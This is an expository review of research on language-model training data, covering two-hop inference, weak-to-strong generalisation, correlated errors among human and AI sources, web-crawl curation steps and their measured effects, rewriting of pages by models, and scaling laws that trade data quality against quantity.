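In this case, no expert knows the answer. Suppose, using names from the invented world, that one expert knows Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss and another knows Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. The two-hop question is who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. Nobody has written the answer down, but it can be inferred by combining the two facts in the corpus.

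Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 two-hop facts, each within a single expert's field. They then asked it two-hop questions that crossed fields. The model knew nearly all of the single facts but answered only 34% of the new questions correctly. Always naming the most common person or place of the right type for the second fact would have scored 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's score to 37%. Its score rose to over 60% when it wrote down the middle step before answering, which splits the problem into two questions that some expert could answer.

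The theoretical explanation assumes that training finds the simplest rule that fits the data. Memorising two-hop facts takes one entry for each, while combining single facts takes one entry per single fact plus a combining rule of fixed size. Combining is therefore simpler once the training set contains enough two-hop facts. With 80,000 of them and about 54,500 single facts, combining should have been simpler here unless the combining rule was large. The 34% result suggests that training favours simple rules less reliably than the theory assumes. The experts in this test also made no mistakes, so the model had an easier task than it would with a real corpus.

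### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger student model learns from the answers of a weaker teacher model and ends up better than the teacher. Researchers study it partly because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) describes the 2023 work that introduced the idea, in which Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model on the answers of a GPT-2-level model. The student closed a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two. However, it had already learned a lot from its own pretraining, so the teacher was not its only source.

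Whether a student model inherits its teacher's errors depends on the kind of error. If the student can draw only straight lines and the teacher's points wobble around the true line, the student can't reproduce the wobble, so it averages it out. But if the teacher's points follow a line with the wrong slope, the student copies that slope exactly.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes this precise for a class of linear students. It splits the teacher's squared error into a part that the student can represent, E_in, and a part that it can't, E_out. The student's error is then E_in + A, where A is the error it would have even with perfect labels. The student therefore beats the teacher if E_out is larger than A. For example, suppose A is 2. If E_in is 1 and E_out is 4, the teacher's error is 5 and the student's is 3. If E_in is 4 and E_out is 1, the teacher's error is still 5, but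 the student's is 6. A teacher's accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful it is to a given student.

The number of examples matters too. Zeinalpour and Najafi analyse a teacher and a student that are the same kind of linear model, so the student has no built-in advantage. The student can still outperform the teacher if the number of teacher-labelled examples falls within certain limits. With too few examples it learns too little, and with too many it reproduces the teacher's noise. They cite large experiments with language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's lead over the teacher as well.

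Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that in the best case the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. They also identify conditions with no improvement. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) points out that a student can filter out noise, but if a teacher cannot represent some part of the truth, its labels leave that part out, and the student learns to ignore something it could have learned.

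These four papers study simple mathematical models. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used language models and tried to remove the teacher's errors before the student saw them. A small network used the teacher's internal activity to estimate how likely each answer was to be right, and the student trained only on the highest-scoring answers. The table gives the results for a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters and a student with 14 billion, both from the Qwen3 family.

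| | General knowledge | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| Student before this training | 79.4% | 0% |
| Student trained on unfiltered labels | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| Student trained on filtered labels | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| Student trained on true labels | 87.0% | 39.9% |

On general knowledge, the student was far ahead of its teacher from the start, so the question is why such poor labels helped it at all. On chess, the teacher solved 7% of the puzzles, but a student trained on its labels solved 38%, even without filtering.

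Filtered labels beat true ones on chess mainly because of which puzzles the filter picked. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the teacher's answers with the true ones, the student scored 43.6%. But filtered chess labels did worse than true ones with the largest student from another model family, OLMo 2, which scored 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with true ones. The filter also had to learn from examples with known answers, so some information about the correct answers came from outside the teacher.

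### Errors that every source shares

Denoising depends on errors being independent, but people's errors often aren't. People read the same books and repeat the same rumours, and a government can make every newspaper print the same false story.

Suppose each source is again right 70% of the time overall on yes-or-no questions, but this time it is right 85% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 10% of the time on the remaining fifth, which concern popular myths.

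| | Ordinary questions | Myths | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 85% | 10% | 70% |
| Majority of three | 93.9% | 2.8% | 75.7% |
| Majority of a very large number | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The vote never gets past 80% overall, and it makes the answers about myths worse. Low-temperature sampling also makes those answers worse, because a model that would occasionally contradict a myth then always repeats it.

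*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. A large enough vote still reaches the truth if shared influences never push the average voter's chance of being right below 50% on any question, although correlation means it takes more voters. No number of voters can help with questions where that chance does fall below 50%. If any two of n votes have correlation γ, the result is about as stable as one from n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. For example, a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 give a result about as stable as one from ten independent voters.

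Training might still favour the truth, because true statements fit together and mistakes don't. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Every problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the mistakes were random. In others, every mistake on a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

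Krestnikov measured how a model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones that could have appeared. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. A model of 86 million parameters gave it 59% when trained on data with random mistakes. When the mistakes followed a consistent false rule, it gave 49%, so it did not favor the correct solution. When the models wrote out solutions at temperature zero, the one trained on random mistakes solved 53% of problems and the one trained on the false rule solved 36%. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern in their probabilities.

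As an exception, the models did show some preference for the truth over a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The models are also far smaller than commercial ones. Still, the main result makes sense, since next-token training rewards predictability and a model can predict a consistent falsehood as easily as a fact. The models preferred the false rule when it was also more common than the truth. When 80% of solutions followed it, they preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

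Popular misconceptions are shared errors of this sort. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those models are long out of date, but the finding shows how a model that imitates the web more closely can also repeat more of its mistakes.

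*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) describes a similar problem with myths about autism. GPT-4 and other older models accepted 44.8% of the myths, while people accepted 36.2%. The models did better than people on myths that the scientific literature has widely debunked, as one would expect if experts wrote much of the text about them. They did worse than people on myths about autistic people's feelings and social abilities. About a fifth of the human participants were close to somebody with autism and may have learned things from that person that few documents contain.

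Replacing human sources with many different AI models doesn't make the sources' errors independent. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent votes would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

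Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may be a defensible reading. But ambiguity can't fully explain the correlated errors, which remained strongly correlated on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators are roughly twice as independent as the models. Repeated calls to a language model can be even less independent. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies trading signals, three calls had a correlation of 0.96 and were worth barely more than one.

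The same problem occurs on questions with a definite answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Comparing sources with each other doesn't reveal an error they all share. If three thermometers all read two degrees too high, their readings still agree. Li and Cai prove that, without true labels, adding the same error to every teacher's answers is indistinguishable from a change in the truth itself, and that the best way to weight the teachers can differ between the two cases. Somebody therefore has to check some answers against the truth, though a modest number may be enough. In their linear setting, with m teachers and n true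 labels, the extra error from imperfect weights shrinks at least as fast as (m − 1)/n, however complex the student's internal representation is.

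## How curation works and what it adds on a fixed computing budget

Developers discard most of the text in a web crawl before training a model. In *DataComp-LM*, the best-documented case, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and kept 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. They tested the curation steps by training models of the same size on the same number of tokens, so that only the choice of text differed.

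A model can train on the same amount of text after this filtering, because the pool is much larger than it needs. In many of the experiments, a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28.8 billion tokens, while the pool for that model size held 1.64 trillion. Training takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOPs with or without a filter, and the filter only changes which text the model trains on. The table gives results at this size, averaged over 22 tasks on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

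| Step | Text removed | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter text extraction | 53% of tokens | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| Language and rule-based filters | roughly three quarters of documents | – | – |
| Deduplication | 26% of tokens | 24.7 | 26.8 |
| Quality classifier | 90% of documents | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Mixing in books, Wikipedia and other sources | none | 31.1 | 29.9 |

Each row comes from a separate experiment, so the scores don't follow on exactly from one row to the next. The "three quarters" is an estimate based on the number of documents in the final dataset. The team did few repeat runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

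### Extraction and rules

Common Crawl stores pages as HTML, in which menus, adverts and copyright notices surround the article. It also supplies plain-text versions, which many open datasets use, but these keep much of the clutter. In one, dozens of unrelated links follow an explanation of when to use a dash. Switching to a stricter extraction program, resiliparse, cut the average page from 2,824 tokens to 1,329 and raised the score by 3.4 points. Text from another program led to a slightly higher score, but that program ran eight times more slowly.

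Next, developers usually identify the language of each page and drop the languages they don't want, so even an excellent page in Swahili is left out of an English corpus. Hand-written rules then remove obvious junk. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, give the example of C4, an early public dataset whose makers dropped lines that didn't end in punctuation. Such rules take little computing power to run, but somebody has to keep adjusting them as the web changes.

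Li and colleagues took their rules from RefinedWeb, a public dataset made entirely from Common Crawl. A model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 36.9 when trained on RefinedWeb, compared with 34.2 to 35.3 for three other public datasets. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the other three datasets also differed from RefinedWeb in using Common Crawl's cluttered plain text.

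### Deduplication

The web contains many copies of the same text. The deduplication program in *DataComp-LM* scans the corpus and keeps a compact record of every 13-token sequence. It deletes a paragraph if more than 80% of the paragraph's sequences are already on record, and it applies the same test to whole documents.

An earlier setting also checked sequences as short as five tokens, which would delete a line like "1 stick of butter" from a recipe because other recipes contain it. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting data scored 32.5% on MMLU, compared with 44.3% for one trained with the 13-token setting, although the two runs also divided the corpus into different numbers of chunks.

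Removing more duplicates isn't always better. One method removed 26% of tokens, and a combination of three others removed 41% but got the same score. The finished dataset still contains so many near-copies that a different method, applied to the whole dataset at once, would remove 85% of its documents. Li and colleagues suggest that only large numbers of copies do harm, or that very thorough deduplication throws out many good pages.

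Ardalani and colleagues report a much larger benefit. They estimate that removing exact duplicates, which leaves 83% of the data, lets a model reach the same loss with 100 times less compute, and that also removing near-duplicates raises the saving to 300 times. That would make a small cut in the data worth more than most other advances in the field. Deduplication clearly helps, but the size of these savings is doubtful. The multipliers come from fitted curves extended far beyond the training runs, and they are inconsistent. Training without near-duplicates supposedly takes ten times less compute than training with only exact duplicates removed, which would make the total saving 1,000 times, not 300. The team also kept the most predictable version in each group of near-duplicates, so part of the gain may come from picking cleaner copies.

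### The quality classifier

A classifier then scores each remaining page. Li and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that scores a document by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on 200,000 random web pages and 200,000 examples of good text. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. The rest were questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with its top-voted answer.

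The choice of good examples made a large difference. The table gives scores for 6.9-billion-parameter models that each trained on 138 billion tokens.

| Examples of good text | Documents kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | all | 38.3 |
| OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages | 10% | 34.7 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 |
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 |
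| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 |
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 |

Filters based on Wikipedia and books, the conventional choices, did worse than using no classifier. The best filter selected text that reads like an answer to a question, and question answering is also the skill that benchmarks test. Together with better training settings, this filter raised the score from 39.7 to 44.1 and MMLU accuracy from 25.5%, about the level of guessing, to 38.3%.

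People were poor judges of which pages help train a model. Sixteen AI researchers and graduate students rated 499 documents as good or bad for training, with three ratings for each document. The filter that agreed with them best, which asked a language model about each page, ranked a document they had called good above one they had called bad 82% of the time. Models trained on the pages it selected scored about 28.5, while models trained on the selections of several fastText filters that agreed less with the raters scored over 31. Li and colleagues suspect that human curators choose too narrow a range of text.

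Asking a large model about every page would also take a great deal of computation. Busa-Fekete and colleagues reduce the amount needed by first sorting documents into a tree of clusters with similar content. A language model then rates a random sample from a cluster. If nearly all the sample is good, they keep the whole cluster, and if nearly all of it is bad, they discard the cluster. Otherwise they split it and repeat the process on the parts.

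A tree cut into K final clusters, with n ratings per sample, provably needs at most 2Kn ratings. With 1,000 clusters and 1,000 ratings per sample, that is 2 million ratings, even for billions of documents. If the method discards clusters in which at most 10% of the sample is good, there is a 95% chance that no more than about 20% of all the discarded text is good. Models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, each trained on 172 billion tokens, did better on average over eight benchmarks when trained on the filtered text than on random samples from the same datasets.

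### Why classifiers help

One might expect a classifier to work by finding web pages that resemble the trusted collection. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that it works mainly by removing bad text. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of trusted and crawled documents gives a document the score

s = T/(T + C)

where T is the probability of that document in the trusted collection and C is its probability in the crawl. Suppose biographies make up 4% of both collections, while physics explanations make up 1% of the trusted collection and 0.1% of the crawl. Biographies score 0.04/0.08 = 0.5 and physics explanations score 0.01/0.011 = 0.91. The filter therefore ranks the physics explanations higher, although the trusted collection contains four times as many biographies. A high score means that a document is unlike the ordinary web as well as like the trusted collection.

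To test this, they divided a trusted collection into tenths by score. As they made the filter stricter, models got better at predicting the highest-scoring tenth and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one. They also tried selecting web text to match the whole trusted collection as closely as possible. When that collection was a varied set of instructions and answers, the resulting models predicted it better but did worse on the benchmark.

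In another experiment, a classifier selected the top 20% of the crawl to serve as a new trusted collection, large enough to train on without repetition. A second classifier, trained on that collection, selected the top 1% of the crawl. The model trained on the 1% got 53.8% of benchmark questions right, compared with 50.1% for the model trained on the new trusted collection. This is less surprising given that the "trusted" text was itself loosely filtered web text. The result shows that selected data can train a better model than the collection used to select it, but not that filtered web pages beat carefully written books.

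Removing junk may not be the whole explanation either. Li and colleagues got better results from training on the top 10% of documents than on the top 20%, even though the additional pages had already passed the rule-based filters. Either most of the web counts as junk for this purpose, or the highest-scoring pages have some advantage beyond not being junk.

### Mixing sources

Developers often add reputable sources to their web text. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, Stack Exchange and computer code. The score rose from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4 and from 25.1 to 26.5 for RefinedWeb, but it fell from 31.1 to 29.9 for their own filtered dataset. Passing the added sources through the same classifier first didn't help.

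The tests mostly measured language understanding, so the results aren't evidence that code and scientific papers are poor data. The team says its models did worse at code and mathematics, and when it trained a larger model for general use, it added collections of code and mathematical text. That model had 7 billion parameters, was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens and got 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B got 66% with 6.6 times as much compute.

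### Rewriting by a model

A language model can also rewrite web pages before another model trains on them. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this. In the standard test, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten text and half original text from the best pages of FineWeb, a public web dataset. The model's score was its average across 12 benchmarks.

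| Rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with solutions | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question and answer | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The best FineWeb pages scored 11.82 without rewriting, and the *DataComp-LM* dataset scored 13.77. Simpler rewrites did less well. For example, text rewritten in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.14 even when mixed with original pages. Repeat runs varied by up to about half a point, so mixing in original pages made no clear difference for the mathematics problems, but it helped the other formats.

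A bigger rewriting model brought little benefit. With mathematics problems, the trained model scored 13.80 when the rewriter was the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, 15.31 with the 1-billion version and 14.76 with the 27-billion version. Results were similar when the model being trained had 6.2 billion parameters. However, one set of more complicated instructions worked better with a 4-billion-parameter rewriter.

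Variety in the rewritten training text mattered more than how well the rewriting model followed instructions. Models trained on rewrites by SmolLM2, a small open model, did better than those trained on rewrites by Qwen3. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics rewrites, all of Qwen3's contained a complete problem and solution, compared with only 68% of SmolLM2's. But 115 of Qwen3's rewrites began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times.

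Rewriting can also recover pages that a filter would discard. The worst FineWeb pages scored 8.83 on their own. When the team rewrote them as tutorials and mixed them with the best pages, the mix scored 12.99, higher than the best pages alone.

However, these comparisons don't count the compute used for rewriting. At an estimated two operations per parameter for each token, writing 10.5 billion tokens with the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 takes about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOPs, or about a quarter of the compute needed to train the 1.2-billion-parameter model. With a 27-billion-parameter rewriter, rewriting takes nearly four times as much compute as training. Processing the original pages adds to both figures. A developer can use the rewritten text to train many models, but on a strict computing budget for one small model, a large rewriter would be a poor use of compute.

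Ardalani and colleagues also found that a mixture of rewritten and natural text works better than either alone, and that the best mixture depends on scale. The table uses their fitted constants for pages rewritten as questions and answers. The larger model has the size and training data of Llama 3.1 405B, far beyond anything they trained, so its losses are extrapolations.

| Share of rewritten text | Predicted loss, 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens | Predicted loss, 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens |
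|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 | 1.80 |
| One third | 3.99 | 1.66 |
| Two thirds | 3.63 | 1.72 |
| All | 3.87 | 1.71 |

### Trading quality against quantity

Filtering usually improves text at the cost of having less of it. *Scaling Laws Revisited* describes this trade by adding a quality factor, Q, to the scaling law:

L(N,D,Q) = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

Q is 1 for clean data and falls towards 0 as the data gets worse. The exponent γ sets how much poor quality hurts. To estimate γ, the team damaged up to half of the documents in a set of web text, replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones. Q was the share of undamaged documents. They trained a small model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens at seven quality levels, and fitted B = 1441.5, β = 0.396, γ = 0.401 and E = 3.439. They used only one model size, so this E includes the size term.

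Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens and half of the documents are damaged.

| Training text | Tokens | Q | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 billion | 0.5 | 3.648 |
| Only the clean documents | 5 billion | 1 | 3.648 |
| A fifth of the clean documents | 1 billion | 1 | 3.834 |
| Clean documents, topped up with new clean ones | 10 billion | 1 | 3.598 |

If half the documents in a training set are damaged, removing them halves the compute and leaves the loss unchanged, because the model was learning almost nothing from them. The loss improves only if the developer uses the saved compute to train on more clean text. A filter so strict that it also discards most of the good documents makes the model worse.

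The first two rows have equal losses because γ and β happen to be nearly equal for this kind of damage. In a translation experiment, the team blanked out half of the tokens in each damaged example instead of replacing them. There γ was 0.173 and β was 0.250, so a half-damaged dataset was worth about 62% of its size in clean text, and throwing out the damaged half would have raised the loss. Real web pages are rarely damaged so uniformly, so the formula is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for predicting the effect of a given filter.

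### Effects on every term of the scaling law

The formula also assumes that quality affects only the data term, but Ardalani and colleagues found that it affects every term. Their suite of datasets, QualityPajama, contains 14 filtered versions of web text and nine partly or wholly rewritten versions. The table gives the constants they fitted before and after removing offensive pages from one version.

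| | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| After | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The larger α lowers the loss but the larger A raises it, and the changes to B and β also have opposite effects on the loss. The team found that each coefficient tends to rise and fall with its exponent, which explains how rankings can change with scale. For example, suppose one dataset has a data term of 100/D^0.2 and another has 1,000/D^0.3. At 1 billion tokens the terms are 1.58 and 2.00, so the first dataset is better. They are equal at 10 billion tokens, and at 100 billion they are 0.63 and 0.50, so the second is better.

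Li and colleagues found more stable rankings when they compared ten curation methods. Scores for 6.9-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.96 with scores for 1.4-billion-parameter models, and 0.84 with scores for 412-million-parameter models. These results are compatible with those from QualityPajama, because Li and colleagues' experiments cover a few hundredfold range of compute and measure benchmark scores, while many of the crossings in QualityPajama are between fitted loss curves at much larger scales. Small experiments therefore seem a reasonable way to choose data for a somewhat larger model, but a risky one for a model thousands of times larger.

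The best model size also depends on the data. For a scaling law of this form, it grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), where C is compute. Ardalani and colleagues put this exponent at 0.477 for the text in the table before offensive pages were removed, so a developer with 100 times as much compute should use a model 9 times as large and 11 times as much text. For the text after the removal, the exponent is 0.299, so the model should be 4 times as large and trained on 25 times as much text.

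### Whether curation only tunes models to benchmarks

A sceptic could say that curation produces models that are good at tests and not much else. The classifier is most open to this criticism because Li and colleagues chose its examples and cut-off by comparing benchmark scores. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that such filtering is only "a way to better align with downstream evaluations".

They base this on a test of whether training on better text also helps a model predict worse text. When they made the worse text by shuffling the tokens in some documents, training on less shuffled text usually gave a lower loss even on the more shuffled text. Text with high classifier scores had no such general advantage. But the test is demanding, because a model trained on hardly any recipes will predict recipes badly even if its training text was excellent for other purposes.

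Rewriting training text can also raise scores on some benchmarks and lower them on others. Niklaus and colleagues found that training on text rewritten as tables raised the score on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, by 18.7 points compared with training on the *DataComp-LM* dataset. But it lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a description, from 9.3 to 7.7. They warn that some of the overall gain may come from the rewritten text matching the format of the benchmarks.

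Leaked test questions don't explain the gains. When Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with MMLU from the training data, accuracy on MMLU rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. In the rewriting study, an audit found traces of test questions in 841 documents per billion tokens before rewriting and 735 after. These checks rule out copying as the explanation, but they don't rule out a bias towards exam-like text.

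The gains from stricter extraction and deduplication are harder to attribute to tuning for the benchmarks, because removing menus and repeated paragraphs doesn't favour any school subject. In the small-model experiments, these two steps added 5.5 points, twice as much as the classifier. Ardalani and colleagues measured loss on 21 kinds of text, including emails, court opinions and film subtitles, instead of using benchmarks, and still found that curation had large effects. However, the ranking of the filtered datasets by their fitted constants differed between kinds of text, so no one filter was best for everything.

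*DataComp-LM* gives mixed evidence on whether filtering helps beyond its 22 main tasks. It includes 31 other tasks, whose average can be worked out from the published scores. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the classifier raised the main score by 2.7 points, but the average on the other tasks fell from 5.4 to 4.9. That looks like tuning to the main tasks, although models this small do little better than guessing on many of the others. With 6.9 billion parameters and about 280 billion tokens, the choice of filter made a large difference on the other tasks too. The model trained on the team's dataset averaged 19.7 on them, compared with 12.2 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset filtered for educational value.

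## Whether large models still need filtered data

Filtering helps when the amount of compute is fixed because the web holds far more text than one training run can use. That changes if compute grows faster than the supply of text. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 20 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters. The filtered *DataComp-LM* dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, so four passes through it supply only about 15 trillion. Each further pass adds less, so at some point a developer might do better with fresh text of lower quality.

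Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested training on the crawl without any filter, the most extreme version of this idea. They concluded that with enough compute, "the best data filter is no data filter".

### Training on the whole crawl

They compare datasets by the lowest loss that any model can reach on them, whatever the cost:

L*(D) = min over M and N of loss(D, M, N)

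Here D is the dataset, M is the number of parameters and N is the number of training steps. A dataset that needs a hundred times more compute still counts as better if it eventually leads to a lower loss.

Finding this minimum for all of Common Crawl would be too expensive, so the team drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them, often for many passes. They measured loss on three other collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a set of synthetic texts. These collections are fairly clean, which makes the test harder for the raw crawl. Nait Saada and colleagues point out that with perfect training, the best way to predict dirty text would always be to train on dirty text.

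The team applied five filters to the 670-million-token pool.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these three filters and similar rules | 13% |
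| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb text after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The smallest model did worse on the raw pool than on the first four filtered versions, and after 100 billion training tokens there was no sign that this would change. Models with 330 million parameters or more also did worse on the raw pool at first, but eventually did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions. Larger models made this switch earlier. The best loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw pool.

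The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, which is very little for a model of that size, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. The model trained on the raw pool still did better. Results on three benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

The English filter alone removes 72% of the tokens, and much of what it removes is presumably ordinary writing in other languages rather than junk. The experiment therefore partly tests whether such writing helps a model predict English, which would be less surprising than a benefit from spam.

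### Random strings and shuffled words

The team also added actual junk text. In one test, they invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents. In the other, they took additional web pages and shuffled the words on each. The largest addition was eight times the size of the original pool, so only about a tenth of the documents in the combined pool were intact.

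Both kinds of junk, random strings and shuffled pages, hurt the 15-million-parameter model. As models grew, random strings did less harm and shuffled pages began to help. At 330 million parameters, all but the largest mixture with shuffled pages had overtaken the plain pool after about 11 billion training tokens. The model trained on the largest mixture was still improving when training stopped at 100 billion tokens.

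Shuffled pages can help because they contain some new information. For example, after "The capital of France is Paris" is shuffled, "France" and "Paris" still occur together. Random strings lack such information, but a small amount of them also lowered the loss slightly. The team suggests that the noise may discourage memorisation, or that the strings may help because, like real text, they have spaces between words of similar length.

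Shuffled pages did have one lasting drawback, in predicting the first word of a document. A model can detect scrambled order after a few words, but it has no such clue at the start. On first tokens, the model trained with twice as much shuffled text as normal text lost its advantage, and Mohri and colleagues don't expect larger models to do better.

### Spare capacity

Their explanation is that a large model can handle junk with parts of the network that don't interfere with the parts it uses for good text. They illustrate this with a very simple linear network of rank r, meaning that it can represent r independent patterns linking inputs to outputs. The data come from several tasks, and the input always reveals which task it belongs to. If the data contain ρ patterns, the lowest possible error is

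σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ᵨ + noise

Each σ² is the error from leaving out one pattern, ranked from largest to smallest. Suppose the data contain two useful patterns, with σ² values of 4 and 3, and two junk patterns, with values of 5 and 1. A network of rank 2 does best by learning the patterns with values of 5 and 4, so it misses the second useful pattern. A network of rank 4 learns all four. This explanation fits the experiments, but the team constructed it afterwards, and it doesn't establish that real language models work this way.

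In an earlier study, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that junk does great damage. They trained small models on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of fact each model stored per parameter. They then made seven eighths of the training text junk, using biographies of 100 million other people. The table converts their results into approximate bits per parameter for the useful facts.

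| Times each useful fact appeared | No junk | Seven eighths junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 300 | – | 0.33 |
| 600 | – | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Most of the people in the junk appeared less than once on average, so the models can't have stored much about them. The junk mainly slowed the learning of useful facts, and longer training repaired much of the damage, as it did for Mohri and colleagues. However, showing each useful fact 1,000 times amid the junk took 80 times as much training as showing it 100 times without junk, and the models still stored less. A fact that appears rarely in a huge crawl may never get that many repetitions, and an average loss over web text could easily hide the missing knowledge.

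The type of junk mattered too. Junk that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people in different words did no harm. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful biography also helped, reducing the loss of capacity at 100 repetitions from twentyfold to twofold, even though nobody told the models what the marker meant. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org could serve the same purpose, so labelling documents by source may provide some of the benefit that developers now get from deleting junk.

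### How strict a filter should be

Developers can usually choose how strictly to filter, and Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the right strictness depends on compute. They trained models that match images to captions, using a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps the best 10%. After 128 million training examples, models trained on the filtered data scored an average of 7.5 percentage points higher across 18 tasks than models trained on the unfiltered pool. After about 450 million, the models trained on the unfiltered pool scored higher.

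By then the models had trained on each filtered pair about 35 times. In the team's formula, an example's usefulness halves every τ repetitions. If τ is 10 and good pairs start with a usefulness of 1, they become less useful than fresh pairs with a usefulness of 0.3 after about 18 repetitions.

Larger models seem to get more out of varied, noisier text, so loosening a filter can help them even when no data is repeated. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and assumes an unlimited supply, so no model trains on the same page twice. According to its fitted curves, the best share of text to keep rises from the top 3% at 10^20 FLOPs to 10% at around 10^22 and 30% at 10^23. The trend was much weaker when the model stayed the same size and only trained for longer.

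Filtering still helps language models at the budgets people have tested. The same paper's filter, set to keep 10% of the data, gave a compute multiplier of 4.7 over no filtering. The cluster-based filter of Busa-Fekete and colleagues raised scores by a relative 1 to 5%. Repeating good text a limited number of times can also work well. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German text, cites experiments in which up to ten passes through a strictly filtered dataset beat one pass through an unfiltered dataset ten times larger.

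Mohri and colleagues compared the raw crawl with RefinedWeb at several pool sizes to estimate when the raw crawl would perform better. The table gives approximate results for a 1-billion-parameter model, with compute calculated from the number of passes.

| Size of raw pool | Passes needed to beat RefinedWeb | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 4 × 10^18 FLOPs |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 4 × 10^19 FLOPs |
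| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 6 × 10^20 FLOPs |

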